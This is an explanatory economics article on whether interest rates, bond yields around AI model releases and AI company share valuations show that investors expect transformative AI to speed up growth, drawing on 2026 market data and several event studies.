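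Even if rich people do set the interest rate, they may not want to spend their gains. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which households save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. An AI boom makes the owners of AI companies richer, and their extra saving pushes rates down even if no one becomes poorer.

Faster growth might also lower the yield on government bonds in particular. It would raise tax revenue, which would make the government less likely to default, so lenders might accept a lower rate.

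### What will an extra dollar buy?

Economists also disagree about γ, and commonly use values from about 0.5 to 5. With ρ at 1%, if 30% growth were certain, the real rate would be 16% with a γ of 0.5 and 151% with a γ of 5. Even the lower figure is far above any rate in the data.

The value of γ hardly matters when the chance of explosive growth is small. In the earlier example, the 10% chance raises the 30-year rate by 0.35 to 0.4 percentage points for any γ in that range, because thirty years of 30% growth would make the bond's payment almost worthless.

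It would be more serious if extra money did not lose value at all as people grew richer. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker argues that growth brings better products and entirely new ones, as well as more of what people already buy. If a dollar will buy something far more valuable in 2045 than it does today, people should save more now, and interest rates should fall.

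Medicine is the most plausible case. Someone who expects AI to produce a $500,000 treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life has a good reason to save. But nobody would need to save for it if incomes rose a thousandfold or AI made the treatment cheap. For rates to stay low, expensive new products would have to keep appearing as fast as incomes grew.

Chow and colleagues add another exception. If people care only about having more than their neighbors, growth that enriches everyone equally leaves them no better off, so they have no reason to save less. In both exceptions, the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

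### Growth of 5% instead of 30%

Interest rates are most useful for judging whether investors expect transformative AI when the expected change is huge and close. In March 2026, Halperin argued in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* that markets still did not expect 30% growth soon, although the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%. But he thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

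The growth forecasts described earlier are smaller still. Economists expected US growth to reach 3.5% by mid-century if AI progress is rapid, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. At γ = 1, the real rate would rise by one point if investors became certain of that extra percentage point of growth. If they instead gave rapid progress a 14% chance, as the economists did on average, it would add only about 0.1 points to the rate.

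Bond prices therefore can't show whether those economists' growth forecasts were too low by a percentage point or two. At the end of 2022, the statistical relationship between real rates and later growth implied US growth of 2.6% a year over the next ten years, almost the same as the economists' forecast, and British growth of 0.7%. Chow and colleagues, who made the calculation, warned that it meant taking the data "far too seriously".

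## Why did real interest rates rise in 2026?

At the end of 2022, just before Chow and colleagues published their essay, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. By December 3, 2026, it had doubled to 3.31%, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Investors who expected explosive growth would push real rates up, but so would large budget deficits, a construction boom or a central bank fighting inflation, and the United States had all three in 2026.

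### Higher yields, lower expected inflation

Most of the recent rise happened within a few months. The average yield on ten-year TIPS was 1.29% in January 2023, 2.41% in October 2023 and 2.09% in December 2024, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. In May 2026 it was still only 1.92%.

Ordinary ten-year government bonds yielded 3.97% on February 27, 2026, their low for the first half of the year (*10Y Treasury Yield in 2026*, 2026). War with Iran followed, and by October 7 the yield had reached 5.35%, the highest since 2002. The 30-year yield rose from 4.64% to 5.72% over the same period (*30Y Treasury Yield in 2026*, 2026; Conlon and Bhaimiya, *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002*, 2026).

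Subtracting the TIPS yield from the ordinary Treasury yield gives a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. The gap also depends on inflation risk and on how easily each bond trades (金融界, *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓*, 2026). The table combines figures from that article, 第一财经's *The two-year Treasury bond yield in the United States rose* (2026) and The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

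| | Ten-year bond | Ten-year TIPS | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | about 4.8% | 2.41% | about 2.4% |
| May 11, 2026 | 4.41% | 1.92% | 2.49% |
| October 1, 2026 | 5.34% | about 2.9% | about 2.4% |
| October 30, 2026 | 4.94% | 2.60% | 2.34% |
| November 27, 2026 | 4.94% | 2.79% | 2.15% |
| December 3, 2026 | 5.07% | 2.93% | 2.14% |

From May 11 to December 3, the ordinary yield rose by about 0.7 percentage points. The real yield rose by a full percentage point while expected inflation fell, so the increase in real yields accounted for the entire rise. In September, *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) found that most of the increase since February was also in real yields.

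British and German ten-year real yields also rose, and by August they were around their highest in more than a decade (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*).

Expected inflation fell, which is evidence against a popular explanation that investors fear governments will let inflation shrink their debts. Investors with that fear would have preferred TIPS to ordinary bonds, and the gap between the two yields would have widened.

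### Central banks and oil

A long-term yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the bond's life, plus a "term premium" for tying up their money. In *Bond Yields*, Rai (2026) attributes 0.5 points of the ten-year yield's 0.8-point rise between late February and early September to higher expected short-term rates, 0.2 to the term premium and 0.1 to expected inflation.

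On this account, the war raised oil prices, so investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates to contain inflation. It did so in September, for the first time since 2023.

Short-term yields rose more than long-term yields, as we would expect if the central bank caused the rise. Between May 11 and December 3, the two-year yield rose by 0.9 percentage points, the ten-year by 0.7 and the 30-year by 0.4.

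Rai's analysis is also evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI. An AI boom in the 2030s would raise short-term rates in that decade, but investors' long-run expectations for those rates had barely changed by September. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to start reversing its increases by the end of 2027. However, economists can't observe the term premium directly, and estimates of it vary by model.

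A temporary tightening also doesn't fully explain the rise in real rates. The yields on two-year and ten-year TIPS together imply a real rate for the last eight of the ten years. That rate rose from about 2.1% in May to 3.0% in December, although most of those eight years come after the period when investors expected the Federal Reserve to be fighting inflation.

### Government deficits

The US government will borrow about $1.9 trillion this year, or 6% of national output. Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) describes a poll in which about 80% of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to higher yields across advanced economies. Many of them stressed that other causes mattered too.

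If deficits caused the rise, countries with small deficits should have avoided it. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Robin Brooks points out that rates rose sharply in essentially every Western economy except Switzerland and Sweden, which have kept their deficits low. Capital Economics' *The bond market isn’t panicking* likewise finds the largest increases in the United States, Britain, France and Italy, where public finances are riskiest.

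This counts against explanations based on AI, because companies in Sweden can use AI too and investors can move money between countries, so an expected AI boom should have raised rates there as well. But two small countries with their own central banks are weak evidence. Ten-year yields also rose by about 0.6 percentage points in Canada and Germany, not much less than the 0.8 points in the United States, although both governments have stronger finances than the US government.

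Timing is a harder problem for the deficit explanation, because the US deficit was already about $1.8 trillion in 2025, when the ten-year yield fell. The size of the deficit alone therefore cannot explain why yields rose in 2026. Investors may have lost patience only that year, or the war may have made them think harder about public debt.

### Borrowing to build data centers

Technology companies' borrowing did rise suddenly. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. At that pace they would borrow about $350 billion in 2026. That would be less than a fifth of the federal deficit, but the increase from 2025 would be larger than the increase in the deficit.

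An investment adviser writing in Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* blames this borrowing for higher interest rates. Investors quoted by Robertson agree it has been a leading cause, along with continued government spending.

Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, tested this explanation with national accounts, which show which parts of the economy save more than they invest. In the technology boom around 2000, companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers. For a few years their borrowing was as large as the US current account deficit, the amount the country borrows from abroad. In early 2026 they were still net savers, and the government was the big borrower. Brooks concludes that the data point "overwhelmingly" to the budget deficit.

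The test has two weaknesses. The data ended in March, a month after yields began to rise and before many of this year's bonds came to market. Companies can also push rates up without becoming net borrowers. If they used to save $500 billion more than they invested and now save only $200 billion more, other borrowers have $300 billion less to draw on.

Even if data centers did raise interest rates, that would not show that anyone expects transformative AI. A company that borrows at 6% to build a data center need only believe that customers will pay enough to cover the cost, and its lenders need only believe that they will be repaid.

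Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, explains how heavy investment raises interest rates. Unless many workers and machines are idle, a country can build more data centers only if people spend less on other things, and higher rates lead them to do that. Spending on rearmament and new energy systems has the same effect, and Donaldson (2026), in *The Bond Market View*, lists both alongside AI.

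Some of this squeeze is visible in the housing market, where sales of existing homes fell in October to their lowest level in 16 years. El-Erian blames AI borrowing for crowding out home buyers (*The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets*, 2026). *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that investment in computers and software is still growing while other business investment is below its recent peak. High rates would hurt home buyers whatever caused them, but AI investment is growing despite those rates, which suggests that strong demand for capital is part of why rates are high.

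### Faster growth

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute the recent rise in long-term yields mainly to inflation and deficits, and about a fifth of it to AI, according to The News International. They think 70% of the AI effect comes from hopes of higher productivity and 25% from technology companies' debt. They note that the ten-year real yield reached 4% in the dot-com boom, so today's 2.9% is not extraordinary for a period of optimism about technology.

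ING's breakdown of the causes is a judgment rather than a measurement. If it applies to the whole rise in the ten-year yield from February to October, hopes for higher productivity added about 0.2 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule with γ at 1, investors would need to raise their forecast of annual growth by only 0.2 percentage points to produce that effect.

Klein agrees that growth explains much of the rise, but this argument does not depend on an AI boom. US incomes are growing by about 7% a year before inflation, so a bond that pays 5% is a poor deal unless the economy slows sharply. Productivity data do not yet show an acceleration like that of 1997 to 2004.

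### The October AI scare

If hopes for AI are holding yields up, yields should fall when investors lose confidence in AI. Two episodes this autumn tested that prediction and gave different results.

In mid-October, bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-center operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns, but would receive only $3.6 trillion. On October 15, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% and the 30-year yield by 0.10 points to 5.43%, even though two reports that day showed higher inflation than expected, which would normally raise yields. Yardeni (2026) concluded in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that investors were expecting less growth because the AI investment boom might slow.

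Yields can also fall in a scare because investors sell risky assets and buy government bonds. The Clark Center's columnist described that week's move as partly a flight into bonds. The same thing may have happened on December 4, when yields fell after a weak jobs report while AI shares were dropping. Mortgage News Daily's *Huge Miss in Payrolls, But Lower Unemployment* attributed the fall in yields more to falling share prices than to the jobs report.

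### Brooks's natural experiment

AI shares fell again in the first week of November, after the midterm elections made investors worry about tighter rules for data centers. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) called this the perfect natural experiment, because bad news for AI should have lowered long-term yields if AI had been driving them up.

Brooks looked mainly at the rate that bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years. Doubling the 20-year yield and subtracting the ten-year yield gives an estimate of this rate. On November 27 the 20-year yield was 5.36% and the ten-year yield was 4.94%, so the implied rate was about 5.8%. During the sell-off, two-year and ten-year yields fell but this rate did not. Brooks takes this as a sign that investors want extra compensation for lending to a government with growing debts.

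Brooks adds that two-year yields rose by 0.05 percentage points on November 6, when employers reported 165,000 new jobs instead of the expected 70,000. The rise was larger than usual for a surprise of this size, and he argues that investors would have reacted less if they thought US growth depended on AI.

The distant rate is a good test of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy in the long run, but a poor test of whether data centers are raising yields now, because companies will do most of their planned building in the next few years. A threat to those plans should lower two-year and ten-year yields first, and both fell. 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points* (2026) lists a ten-year yield of 4.84%, 0.1 percentage points lower than on October 30.

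Brooks's own measure also gave the opposite result in October. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.10, so the implied rate for the last twenty of those thirty years fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

Neither episode is strong evidence, because AI's effect on yields is small. If AI accounts for a fifth of the rise since February, it has added less than 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield. A scare that reversed a quarter of that increase would lower the yield by about 0.07 points. Other news can easily hide a change that small. In the week after Brooks wrote, an inflation report and remarks by Federal Reserve officials helped raise the yield from 4.84% to 5.14%. The elections may also have changed investors' expectations about government deficits, which would have moved the distant rate for reasons unrelated to AI.

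November as a whole supports Brooks's view somewhat better. The ten-year yield was 4.94% on both October 30 and November 27, but the real yield rose by 0.19 percentage points and expected inflation fell by the same amount. AI shares sold off heavily that month, and fading hopes for growth should have lowered real yields. Higher real yields probably caused some of the fall in share prices.

### How much explosive growth would explain the rise?

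The 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, when Halperin saw no sign that investors expected 30% growth soon. It has since risen by almost 0.6 percentage points. In the model he built with Chow and Mazlish, a rise in this rate roughly equals the increase in the annual chance of transformation that investors expect. If nothing else had changed since March, investors would have raised that chance by about 0.6 percentage points, which adds up to roughly one in six over thirty years. If hopes for AI explain only the share of the rise that ING attributes to them, the figure is about 2%.

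The chance of transformative AI implied by real interest rates depends heavily on the baseline. The rate has risen 1.7 points since the end of 2022, which would imply a 40% chance over thirty years if AI were the only cause. But the model predicts a rate of 2.8% without AI, and today's rate is only half a point higher. Measured against that baseline, investors see about a 10% chance within twenty years.

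Ordinary optimism about growth could explain the same rise. With γ at 1, real rates would rise by 0.6 points if investors raised their growth expectations from 2.5% to 3.1% a year. The median economist expects growth above 3.1% by mid-century under rapid AI progress.

The 30-year real rate is still far below the 9% or more that the model implies for a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years.

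## How do bonds and shares react to AI news?

The level of interest rates depends on too many things to show what investors believe about AI, so researchers have studied how yields and share prices change around the release of new AI models. Long-term bond yields have tended to fall around these releases, although the Ramsey rule implies that they should rise if investors come to expect faster growth. The stock market as a whole has shown no clear reaction, but some companies' shares have made large gains or losses.

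### How an event study works

The event study of the 2016 presidential debate covered a single piece of news. To study several, researchers can measure how a price or yield changed in a fixed window around each date and average the changes. They then repeat the calculation for thousands of sets of randomly chosen "placebo" dates. If only 2% of those sets show an average change as large, the result is unlikely to be due to luck.

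Researchers can usually learn very little about bonds from a single event. Suppose a yield's daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. Over thirty trading days, the total change has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, which would hide an effect of 0.1 points. Averaging over thirty separate events cuts this noise to 0.06 points, so the effect becomes easier to detect. Lengthening each window to sixty days raises the noise to about 0.085 points.

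Short windows therefore give more precise results, but they can miss the reaction. Some outsiders see new models before the public does and may tell others or trade on what they know. The research organization METR, for example, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Investors can also take days to work out what a new model means.

### Yields around 30 releases

Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Their main window runs from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and they also report results for 15 days on each side.

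Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. The table shows how often random dates from the same years would produce a change at least as extreme.

| Maturity | Ordinary bonds, 15 days | Ordinary bonds, 30 days | TIPS, 15 days | TIPS, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
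| 2 years | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 5 years | 1% | 5% | 2% | 11% |
| 10 years | under 1% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| 20 years | under 1% | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| 30 years | 1% | 10% | no data | no data |

Tests of this many bonds should produce a few impressive results by luck. After a correction for that, the probability of a result at least this strong arising by chance is 3.9% for the short window and 13.2% for the long one. Allowing for the choice between two windows doubles the short-window figure to 7.8%. Another test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the bond data forward or backward in time, gives 8.0% and 15.0%. The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is suggestive rather than strong.

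Overlapping windows make the problem harder. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025. The long windows contain 1,830 days in total, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days, so an average day falls in more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by adding effects together. If a day comes three days after one release and ten days before another, they treat that day's change in yield as

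α₃ + α₋₁₀ + other news

where each α is the effect of a release on a day at that distance from it. Summing the α's gives the total effect of a release. The method works only if every release has the same effect, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

The results are stronger when the releases are split by how forecasts changed. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where it moved earlier. For these, the corrected figures are 0.7% for the short window and 4.0% for the long one. Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by more. The rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61 in the short window, but only 0.22 in the long one.

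Yields did not rise around the other 13 releases, even though slower progress should raise yields if faster progress lowers them. This is possibly because those releases were also good news about AI progress. On average, Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of human-level AI before 2040 by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17. But that probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the earliest releases.

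Unrelated news could also explain some of the fall. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any one date barely changes the results, but dropping certain pairs or groups of three makes them statistically insignificant. The fall around the 17 releases persists at long maturities after controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

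### Changes since 2025

The paper's conclusions have changed more than its main finding. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered 15 model release dates in 2023 and 2024, including some for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the paper suggested that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth.

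The September 2025 version used medians instead of averages, and the results were clearest for bonds of 20 years or more. In that version, Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether yields moved unusually far in either direction around releases. They had expected large moves because some releases should please investors and others disappoint them. The moves were ordinary in size but mostly downward.

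Some release dates also changed between versions. The 2025 versions dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to March 28, 2024, and the 2026 version dates it to May 15. The 2026 version also replaces OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, with a preview released in September. Either choice is reasonable, but such choices give researchers a lot of freedom. The 2025 releases come closest to a fresh test because the original analysis left them out. Yields again fell around the nine that brought forecast dates forward, but that is too few for a precise estimate.

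### Lower growth or less risk of extinction?

In the Ramsey rule with extinction risk, r = ρ + δ + γg, a fall in the real rate (r) means investors expect slower growth (g), see less risk of extinction (δ), or both. Andrews and Farboodi also include in δ the chance that the economy becomes so rich that nobody lacks anything, because an extra dollar would be worthless in that case too.

In the simplest form of their model, with γ set to 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. In the two 2025 versions, the second figure was 0.132 and 0.208 points, so the estimate is sensitive to the sample and the method.

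A change in extreme risk cannot be the whole explanation, because it would change the prices of ordinary bonds and TIPS of the same maturity by the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained value relative to TIPS, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, because people save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi reject this explanation because of how interest rates fell at different horizons. Consider a loan that two parties agree today, which will start in ten years and last n years. In their model, its annual rate is approximately

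constant + δ + γμ − ½γ²nσ²

where μ is expected long-run growth and σ is the standard deviation of investors' beliefs about it. Because n multiplies σ², uncertainty matters more for longer loans: an error in the growth rate compounds every year. At γ = 2, raising σ from 1 to 1.22 percentage points would cut the rate on a one-year loan by 0.01 points and the rate on a ten-year loan by 0.10 points. Instead, they found a fall of about 0.1 points whatever the length of the loan.

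The test rules out only one kind of uncertainty. If investors expected growth to vary more from year to year, all these rates would fall by the same amount, as they would if expected growth fell. An increase in the standard deviation of annual growth from 2 to 3 points would be enough, though that would be a large change for one AI release to cause. The model also treats the country as a single household, so it leaves out workers' fears about their own jobs.

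The estimates become implausible when added together. Over 30 releases, they imply that expected growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, or that the annual chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points. If investors now expect the same growth as the Philadelphia Fed's panel, they must have expected almost 4% before ChatGPT. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, they must have started with an annual chance of at least 2.9%, or about 45% over twenty years. In Chow and colleagues' model, a chance that high would have put the real rate near 5.7% at the end of 2022, but the actual rate was 1.6%.

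Investors could have become more hopeful, or more afraid, between releases and then less so at each release, but other investors would eventually notice this pattern and remove it by buying bonds before the next release. Companies often keep release dates secret, which makes this trade harder but not impossible.

In "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", the economists Andrews and Farboodi argue that investors take the possibility seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to it. The blog Marginal Revolution instead answered the title's question with "No" when it reprinted the paper's 2025 abstract. If the price movements are real, they show that investors think AI matters to the whole economy, but not that investors expect it to make growth faster.

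### Did the releases disappoint?

The Metaculus results count against the idea that yields fell because investors had expected even better models and lowered their hopes for growth. Yields fell most when forecasters thought progress was speeding up. Bond investors may have had higher expectations than Metaculus forecasters, but then shares in Nvidia, which supplies several of the AI companies, should also have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in Nvidia's share price.

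Yields could also fall because investors expect AI to make goods cheaper and so expect less inflation. That can explain only part of the result, because TIPS yields also fell, and lower expected inflation would not reduce them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) estimates that the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of proprietary models, and the 30-year TIPS yield by 0.07 to 0.10 points. By these figures, lower expected inflation accounts for a little less than half of the fall in the Treasury yield.

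### Saving out of fear

PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, thinks AI makes workers worry about their jobs and save more in safe bonds. It looked at the 43 days since January 2023 on which one of five AI companies released an important model, and measured changes in the real interest rate that bond prices imply for a five-year period starting in five years. That rate rose by about one percentage point over the whole period, but its changes on the 43 release days added up to a fall of about one point.

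PIMCO did not report how often 43 random days would produce such a fall. If daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, the 43-day total would have a standard deviation of about 0.39 points, so a one-point fall would be surprising. It would be much less surprising if the daily standard deviation were 0.08 points. PIMCO also sells bonds, so it has an interest in concluding that AI is good for them.

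Precautionary saving fits the Metaculus results well, because faster progress would frighten workers more. It also resembles Maresca's second model, in which people who live on wages drive down the safe interest rate. But according to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, that model predicts a "muted" effect on bond yields at all maturities, even if businesses adopt AI quickly. If the arrival of AGI would barely move yields, the release of one chatbot should not lower them by 0.1 points.

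Caballero's explanation is that AI makes rich people richer and they save most of the gain. If so, share prices should rise around the releases that lower yields, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia rose clearly around the 17 releases.

### Safer government debt

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields fall because investors expect faster growth. Growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, which makes the debt safer. They cite US Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in spending that Congress doesn't set each year.

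They calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. The ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 points over the fifteen days around each of 17 releases. Investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release to cause that fall. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a similar fall in yields implies a cut of 0.049 points in expected growth, so even whether investors appear to have raised or lowered their forecasts depends on the model.

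If Kung and colleagues are right, insurance against a US default should become cheaper after good AI news. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the price of five-year insurance. Yields on high-quality corporate bonds also fell about as much as government yields, although safer government debt should have lowered government yields more. PIMCO accepts Kung and colleagues' argument as part of the explanation. It attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, which safer debt could cause, though other things could too.

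### Open models and the role of chance

The most serious challenge comes from Björkegren, who widened the set of releases to include "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The wider set has 23 open and 24 proprietary models. The 30-year yield rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the open releases, and the change was close to zero for both types together.

Open and proprietary models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one would frighten workers and the other reassure them. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more companies to invest in their own AI systems, which would increase borrowing. He also considers whether release dates coincide with unrelated market movements.

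He compared releases by license, test score, distance from the best model, change in the Metaculus forecast and, for open models, country of origin. Only the license made a consistent difference, and the chance of a gap that large arising by luck was below 1%. Across five comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is still only about 5%. However, the rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around proprietary ones, and was sometimes hard to distinguish from the market's trend.

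Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast date forward and those that pushed it back, while Andrews and Farboodi's strongest results depend on that difference. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which publish open models, the fall around releases that brought the date forward remained but was less significant.

The October 2026 scare described above makes these results harder to interpret, because yields fell then on bad news about AI companies' revenue. Both results could be right, since investors might save more when models improve and expect fewer data centers when revenue weakens. But an explanation that fits every fall in yields is difficult to test. Luck could reasonably explain a good part of what these studies found, and precautionary saving is the most plausible alternative.

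### DeepSeek and Nvidia

The best-known market reaction to an AI model came in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on January 20. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% a week later, on January 27, wiping out a record $589 billion of the company's value, so a study of the release date alone would have missed the fall.

Investors feared that companies would spend less on chips if they could build good AI cheaply. But cheaper AI helps most of the economy by lowering costs for every business that uses it. The S&P 500 fell by only about 1.5% that day, mostly because of Nvidia. The fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore not evidence that investors expected AI to contribute less to growth. They may have expected Nvidia to receive less of the gain.

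### Companies whose workers could use AI

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang studied whether the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, led investors to favor companies whose employees did work that AI could help with or take over.

To measure this, Eisfeldt and colleagues gave an OpenAI model descriptions of 19,265 tasks from a database of US occupations. The model classified each task by whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality of the work. The researchers combined these answers into a score for each occupation, then used public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to calculate a score for each company.

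They compared the fifth of companies with the highest scores to the fifth with the lowest. In the two weeks after the release, the high-scoring companies' shares returned 5% more. By the end of March 2023, the gap, adjusted for movements in the whole market, had grown to more than 9%. It also appeared between companies in the same industry, so a rise in technology shares does not fully explain it.

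The results varied a lot by industry. Financial companies as a group lost value, but those with high scores did much better than those with low ones. In real estate, the high-scoring companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to replace them. Because the study covers only one event, other news affecting the same kinds of companies in those weeks could have contributed to the gap.

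### The software sell-off of February 2026

A little over three years later, investors were selling shares in companies that AI might replace. As noted earlier, software shares fell by a third, with IBM losing 13% on February 23. The Kent Clark Center attributes the fall to a new fear that AI would succeed too well and ruin businesses in software, accounting and law. It names Citrini Research's scenario and coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code as causes.

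IBM had ranked first among the largest US companies in Eisfeldt and colleagues' measure of exposure to AI. In 2022 investors favored companies like IBM because AI could lower their costs by doing some of their employees' work. In 2026 they worried that IBM's customers could use AI to do without IBM. The same exposure can therefore raise or lower a company's value, depending on whether the company keeps the savings.

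### Winners, losers and growth

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), the Yale research on AI tokens mentioned earlier, covers a longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026. It measures exposure by how closely a company's share price followed weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use.

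In the five days around releases by the leading AI companies, the most exposed shares returned 1.7% more than the least exposed. The gap shrinks to 0.9%, and is only marginally significant, after adjustment for other features known to affect returns, such as company size. The most exposed shares also returned 0.34% a week more when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with such releases, so release dates do not explain the whole difference in returns.

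Their measure identifies different companies from those in the ChatGPT study. Occupations that involve a lot of analysis score high in Eisfeldt and colleagues' measure but tend to score low in this one. Earlier measures of occupations' exposure to AI explain less than 2% of the variation in the new scores. An investor therefore cannot expect one study's results to apply to the companies that the other identifies as exposed.

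Neither study can show what investors expect of the whole economy, because each subtracts one group of shares from another. Suppose that a piece of AI news changes the value of every share by m, adds a further a to the most exposed companies and takes b from the least exposed. The gap between the two groups is

(m + a) − (m − b) = a + b

and m, the part that might reflect expectations of growth, has disappeared. The 5% gap after ChatGPT could mean that the exposed companies gained 12% and the others 7%, or that they lost 2% and 7%. The US market as a whole fell by more than 4% around that time, which also says little about AI, because all the other news of those weeks moved it too.

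## What growth do the valuations of AI companies assume?

Comparing groups of shares cancels out investors' expectations for the whole economy. A single company's price can be more informative, because if we assume a required return, we can calculate how much profit the company must eventually earn to justify that price. The profit Anthropic would need is enormous for one company, but small enough that its investors need not expect faster economic growth.

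### Working backward from Anthropic's price

The constant-growth formula does not suit a company that is growing much faster than it can forever. A simpler method is to pick a year by which growth should have settled down. If the company pays nothing to shareholders until then, its value has to grow at the required return k, so

profit in year T = price today × (1 + k)^T / price-earnings ratio in year T

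Investors would require a return of about 10% a year with a real interest rate of 3%, an equity premium of 5% and inflation of 2%. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so it would have to be worth $4.54 trillion ten years later to provide that return. If its price-earnings ratio, the price investors pay for each dollar of annual profit, is then 20, its annual profit must be $227 billion.

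Wachter and Wachter put US output at about $31.5 trillion in 2026. With real growth of 2.5% and inflation of 2%, it would reach about $48.9 trillion in 2036, and Anthropic's profit would equal 0.46% of that output. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Required return | Profit at 30 times earnings | Profit at 20 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $126 billion (0.26% of output) | $189 billion (0.39%) |
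| 10% | $151 billion (0.31%) | $227 billion (0.46%) |
| 15% | $236 billion (0.48%) | $354 billion (0.72%) |

Anthropic currently earns far less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, mostly because the company had to rent expensive computing power at short notice. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable costs, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, or about $10 billion a year at that quarter's rate. Fortune (2026) calculated that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be priced like the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares.

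In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), the valuation specialist Aswath Damodaran instead worked forward, valuing the company on the path he considered most likely. According to 金融界, he expected revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%, which gave a value of $1.48 trillion. The backward calculation gives a similar figure for revenue. With a 20% tax rate and a 27% margin, an after-tax profit of $227 billion requires revenue of slightly more than $1 trillion. That is about fifteen times the present rate, or growth of 31% a year for ten years.

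Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, which is much faster growth than the required 31% a year. But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two. Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). Even if it meets that projection, revenue would still have to grow by about 23% a year for the eight years after that.

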